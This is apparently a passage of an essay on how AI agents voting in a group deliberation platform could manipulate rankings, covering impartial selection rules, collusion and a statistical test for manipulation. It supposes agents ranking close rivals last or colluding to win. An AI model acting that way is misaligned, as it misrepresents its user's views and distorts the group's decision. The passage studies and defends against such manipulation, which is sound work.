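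| Contest | All sincere | Three agents rank A last |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4–3 | 4–3 |
| B against C | 5–2 | 5–2 |
| A against C | 5–2 | 2–5 |
| Schulze result | A wins | B wins |

The three agents that rank A last are B's author and the two others whose users like B best. The chain from B through C to A now has strength 5, while A's direct win over B has strength 4, so B wins. B's author cast no vote on B, but it helped B by ranking its closest rival last. Ignoring self-rankings still stops an author from lifting its own statement above one that its user prefers.

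Human candidates who vote face the same temptation. *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) describes the vote for the best male footballer of 2021. Robert Lewandowski won with 48 votes, and Lionel Messi came second with 44. Lewandowski had voted for Messi, but Messi had not voted for Lewandowski. Nobody can be sure why either player voted as he did.

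### How much self-rankings matter when nobody is scheming

In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six GPT-4o and Claude models answered the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, without seeing which model had written each one. On a set of general questions, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o ranked its own answers 2.52 on average, while the other five models ranked them 2.93. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked its own answers 3.02 on average, and the others ranked them 3.93.

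Gao and colleagues combined the rankings with the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the order that disagrees least with the individual rankings. Leaving out the self-rankings changed the combined result only slightly. Across the three sets of questions they highlight, no model's average rank moved by more than about 0.31. The combined rankings matched human preferences about equally well with or without self-rankings.

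In a deliberation, however, only first place counts, and a small change can alter the winner when scores are close. On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.25 to 2.37 when self-rankings counted, but Sonnet led 2.33 to 2.51 without them. These models had no stake in the result, and Gao and colleagues leave strategic behaviour to future work. Their figures therefore show the effect of removing self-rankings when models favour their own text, but not when agents deliberately mark down rivals.

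### A stricter requirement

A rule is impartial if an agent's vote can never change the chance that its own statement wins. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) studies this requirement for a group that chooses one of its members for a prize. The results carry over to statements if a vote for a person is treated as a vote for the statement that person's agent wrote.

Suppose each agent i has written one statement and casts a vote xᵢ for one or more statements by others. Let x₋ᵢ stand for everyone else's votes, and pᵢ for the probability that agent i's statement wins. The rule is impartial if

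pᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = pᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, any two votes xᵢ and xᵢ′ it could cast, and any votes by the others. The agent can still influence which of the other statements wins.

Choosing the statement with the most votes is not impartial, even if nobody can vote for their own. If two statements lead with three votes each, and the author of one voted for the other, that author can win outright by voting for a third statement instead.

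Under an impartial rule, an agent that cares only about winning gains nothing by misreporting or by being honest, so its vote will depend on whatever else guides it. A prompt to rank as its user would may be enough to make it vote honestly.

Impartiality also limits how secret a ballot can be. Holzman and Moulin consider rules that involve no chance and give each agent one vote. They prove that if such a rule is impartial and depends only on the vote totals, the same statement wins however the agents vote. The platform therefore has to know which agent cast each vote, though it can still hide this from the other agents.

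### Half vote, half can win

Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, proposed an impartial rule that relies on chance. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Once the agents have written their statements, the platform tosses a coin for each agent to make it either a voter or a candidate.
2. The platform sets aside the voters' statements and the candidates' votes.
3. The candidate statement with the most votes from the voters wins. If there are no candidates, the platform picks a statement at random.

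A voter's statement can't win and a candidate's vote doesn't count, so no agent can improve its own statement's chances by voting differently.

Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, give a short proof of how well this works. Suppose the most popular statement has Δ votes when every vote counts. Its author becomes a candidate with probability 1/2. When that happens, on average half of its supporters are voters, so it has Δ/2 votes that count. The winner has at least as many. The winner's expected number of votes is therefore at least

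1/2 × Δ/2 = Δ/4,

or a quarter of the top vote count.

The worst case is a pool in which only one agent has voted for anything. That vote helps only if the agent that cast it becomes a voter and the agent that received it becomes a candidate, which happens about a quarter of the time. Fischer and Klimm show that the guarantee improves when the top statement has more support. For an even number of votes Δ, it is

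1/2 − C(Δ, Δ/2) / 2^(Δ+2),

where C(Δ, Δ/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the Δ supporters. This gives 37.5% of the top count for 2 votes and about 45% for 16, the most a statement can receive among 17 agents. The guarantee never reaches one half, because the rule sets the most popular statement aside half the time.

### Taking the agents one at a time

Fischer and Klimm's permutation mechanism wastes fewer votes. The platform puts the agents in a random order, and the first agent's statement becomes the provisional winner with a score of zero. The platform then goes through the later statements in order, counting each one's votes from agents earlier in the order, except the provisional winner's author. If the count is at least the provisional winner's score, the new statement becomes the provisional winner. Its score is that count, plus one if the author of the statement it replaced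 voted for it.

Suppose A, C and D all vote for B's statement, and B votes for C's. If the order is A, B, C, D, A's statement leads first with a score of zero. B's statement has no countable votes yet, but a tie is enough to take the lead. A's vote is then added, giving B's statement a score of 1. Neither C's nor D's statement can match that, so B's statement wins.

B's statement leads at first if the order is B, A, C, D, but A's replaces it. C's statement then replaces A's with the help of B's vote, and wins. B's statement has three votes to C's one, but it loses because it came too early for any of those votes to count.

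The mechanism is impartial because it uses an agent's vote only when that agent's own statement can no longer win. On average, the winner has at least half the top vote count. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) proves that this guarantee rises to two-thirds if every agent votes for exactly one other statement. It also gives a slightly better rule for this case, with a guarantee of 66.9%, and shows that no impartial rule can guarantee more than 72.4% for groups of every size.

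### Two agents who vote for each other

Rules that use no randomness can do much worse. In *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights*, Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg (2023) explain why with an example of two agents, X and Y, who vote for each other's statements. The rule has to pick one statement, say X's. If Y withdraws its vote, impartiality requires that Y's statement still loses, so X's wins with no votes, although Y's has one.

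Adding randomness to the rule helps, but no impartial rule can guarantee more than half the top vote count when agents may abstain. Suppose X and Y are the only agents, they vote for each other, and each one's statement wins half the time. If Y withdraws its vote, impartiality requires Y's chance of winning to stay at one half. Y's statement is then the only one with any support, yet it loses half the time.

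Holzman and Moulin proved that when every agent must vote for exactly one other agent's statement, no deterministic impartial rule can satisfy two modest conditions: that a statement wins if every other agent votes for it, and that a statement with no votes never wins.

Designers have more options if the group is allowed to reach no decision. Suppose each agent has one vote, and a statement wins only if more than half of all the agents vote for it. At most one statement can win, and no author can affect whether its own statement wins. A deliberation can reasonably conclude that the group has no agreed position, though a prize committee might find it awkward to choose nobody.

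The drawback is that a compromise may never qualify. Among 17 agents, a statement needs nine votes, and one that everybody likes second best might get none. Letting agents vote for several statements does not solve the problem. Cembrano and colleagues, who describe the Messi vote, proved that any impartial rule that doesn't use randomness will then sometimes choose either nothing or a statement that nobody supports, even though everyone but its author supports another statement.

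### Adding a prediction of the winner

An impartial rule can do better if it starts with a good guess about which statement is most popular. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) suggest that the guess could come from a language model that takes no part in the vote. Their rule changes the permutation mechanism's random order so that the predicted statement tends to come late, when most of its votes can count.

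If agents may vote for any number of statements, the designer chooses a confidence level ρ between 1/2 and 1. The winner's expected vote count is at least ρ times the highest count if the prediction is right, and at least 1 − ρ times if it's wrong. With ρ = 0.8, for example, the guarantees are 80% and 20% of the highest count. Cembrano and colleagues prove that no impartial rule can offer a better trade-off.

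The trade-off is more attractive when each agent has exactly one vote. Putting the predicted statement last guarantees the platform the full top count if the prediction is right and half of it otherwise. Without a prediction, the permutation mechanism guarantees two-thirds of the top count.

The Habermas Machine's reward model, which predicts how participants will rank statements, could supply such a guess. But impartiality only prevents agents from using their votes to affect their own statement's chances. If the model bases its prediction on participants' opinions, an agent could still improve its statement's chances by changing the opinion it submits. Whoever runs the model would also gain some influence over the result.

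### What impartial rules leave unsolved

All these guarantees address the win motive. Alon and colleagues assume that agents care only about whether they win themselves, which they note is how they avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They also allow for agents that care a little about whether someone they support wins, but not about which one. An agent with an outcome motive has more detailed preferences. For example, the agent for the user at 9 would rather see 7 win than 5, even if the user could accept both.

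An agent that cannot affect the fate of its own statement can still gain by misreporting its ranking. The random split would remain impartial if the platform applied the Schulze method to the voters' rankings. But suppose all nine agents in the original burying example became voters, and other agents had written A, B and C. The three agents whose users like B best could still make B win by ranking A last.

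Impartial rules don't make authors write sincerely either. A statement's chance of winning still depends on how other agents vote, so the agent that wrote 6 to beat a statement at 7 would have the same reason to do so. If the platform tossed the coins before anyone wrote, half the agents would not write statements, much as in Propose or Vote but with roles assigned by lot, and the rest would still want to write whatever would win.

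The random split is also vulnerable to cooperation. Two agents who agree to vote for each other both improve their chances, because one may become a voter while the other becomes a candidate. A user who sends several agents could arrange this without anyone else's help. Alon and colleagues show that, with n agents, a rule that prevents any pair from both gaining in this way can guarantee at most 1/(n − 1) of the top vote count. For a group of 17, that is 1/16, barely better than the 1/17 guaranteed by picking a statement at random.

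### The price in a small group

Discarding votes and statements harms the result when there are few of them. Suppose the agents for the users at 0, 2, 5, 9 and 10 each write their user's exact position. If everyone ranks sincerely and every vote counts, the statement at 5 always wins. If the platform uses the random split, applies the Schulze method to the remaining rankings and breaks ties at random, the statement at 5 wins only about 27% of the time.

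Half the time, the agent that wrote the statement at 5 becomes a voter, so its statement can't win. In other cases, the remaining voters don't represent the group. For example, if only the agent of the user at 0 votes, the statement at 2 wins.

On Habermolt, an agent adds a statement only if it thinks an important position is missing, so some agents may write nothing. These agents have no statement of their own to promote, so the platform can safely count all their votes. A rule that let only these agents vote would be impartial and would keep every statement eligible to win. In a group of 17 with four authors, 13 votes would count.

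However, users whose agents write statements would lose their say in the vote. If the agents for the users at 9 and 10 wrote the statements, the middle voter among the other three would be the user at 2 instead of the user at 5. If every agent wrote a statement, nobody would be left to vote.

### Looking for manipulation instead

Since impartial rules have a drawback even when everyone is honest, a platform might first check whether anyone is manipulating the vote. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) designed a statistical test to detect this in settings such as courses where students rank each other's work.

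For each participant, the test compares the final place of their own work with its average place if they had ranked the others at random. An honest ranking may help or hurt its author's work, but a successful manipulator's ranking tends to help. The test adds up these differences, then repeats the calculation many times with the authors' names shuffled so that no one is assigned a work they ranked. If the real total is more favourable to the authors than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports manipulation.

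Stelmakh and colleagues prove that at this setting the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever rule combines the rankings. The proof assumes that the organisers assigned works to reviewers at random and that honest reviewers' judgements are unrelated to their own work.

To find out how people manipulate rankings, researchers had 55 students on an AI course play a game. Each student played as one of 20 players, who had different values from 1 to 20. Each player saw the values of four others and ranked them, and the game combined all the rankings with the Borda count. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings to improve their own final place. The students played four rounds against bots that ranked honestly, with feedback after each, and a fifth against each other.

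In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. Most soon learned to put their closest rivals last and players far above or below them first. The table shows how many used this strategy and how often the test detected manipulation. In the version with outside rankings, the test also used an honest ranking of the same players for comparison.

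| Round | Ranked closest rivals last | Detected with outside rankings | Detected without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 53% | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 78% | 9% | 8% |

With outside rankings, the test worked well in the first four rounds. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low detection rate in the fifth mainly to an unlucky assignment of players to reviewers, because the test did better in simulations with new assignments. Without outside rankings, the detection rate was often little higher than the false-alarm rate. The test is designed to detect only manipulation that succeeds, and a trick that works against honest rivals may fail when everyone else is manipulating too.

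The test would not work on the current version of Habermolt, because every agent ranks the whole pool. Even if the platform removed the self-rankings, the only statement an agent hadn't ranked would be its own, so there would be only one way to assign the authors' names. For the test to work, the platform would have to give each agent a random selection of statements to rank.

The assumption about honest judgements is a more serious problem. An agent's statement and ranking both reflect the same user's views, so they will be related even if the agent is honest. The limit on false alarms would then no longer hold.

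A platform could instead compare each author's rankings with those of an otherwise identical agent that has written nothing, provided it runs the agents itself. Over many deliberations, this could reveal both failed and successful attempts at manipulation and show which agents were responsible, whereas Stelmakh and colleagues' test can only detect manipulation in the group as a whole. The comparison wouldn't work for agents that users run elsewhere, because the platform can't copy their prompts and memories. Those are also the agents that users can most easily tell to win.
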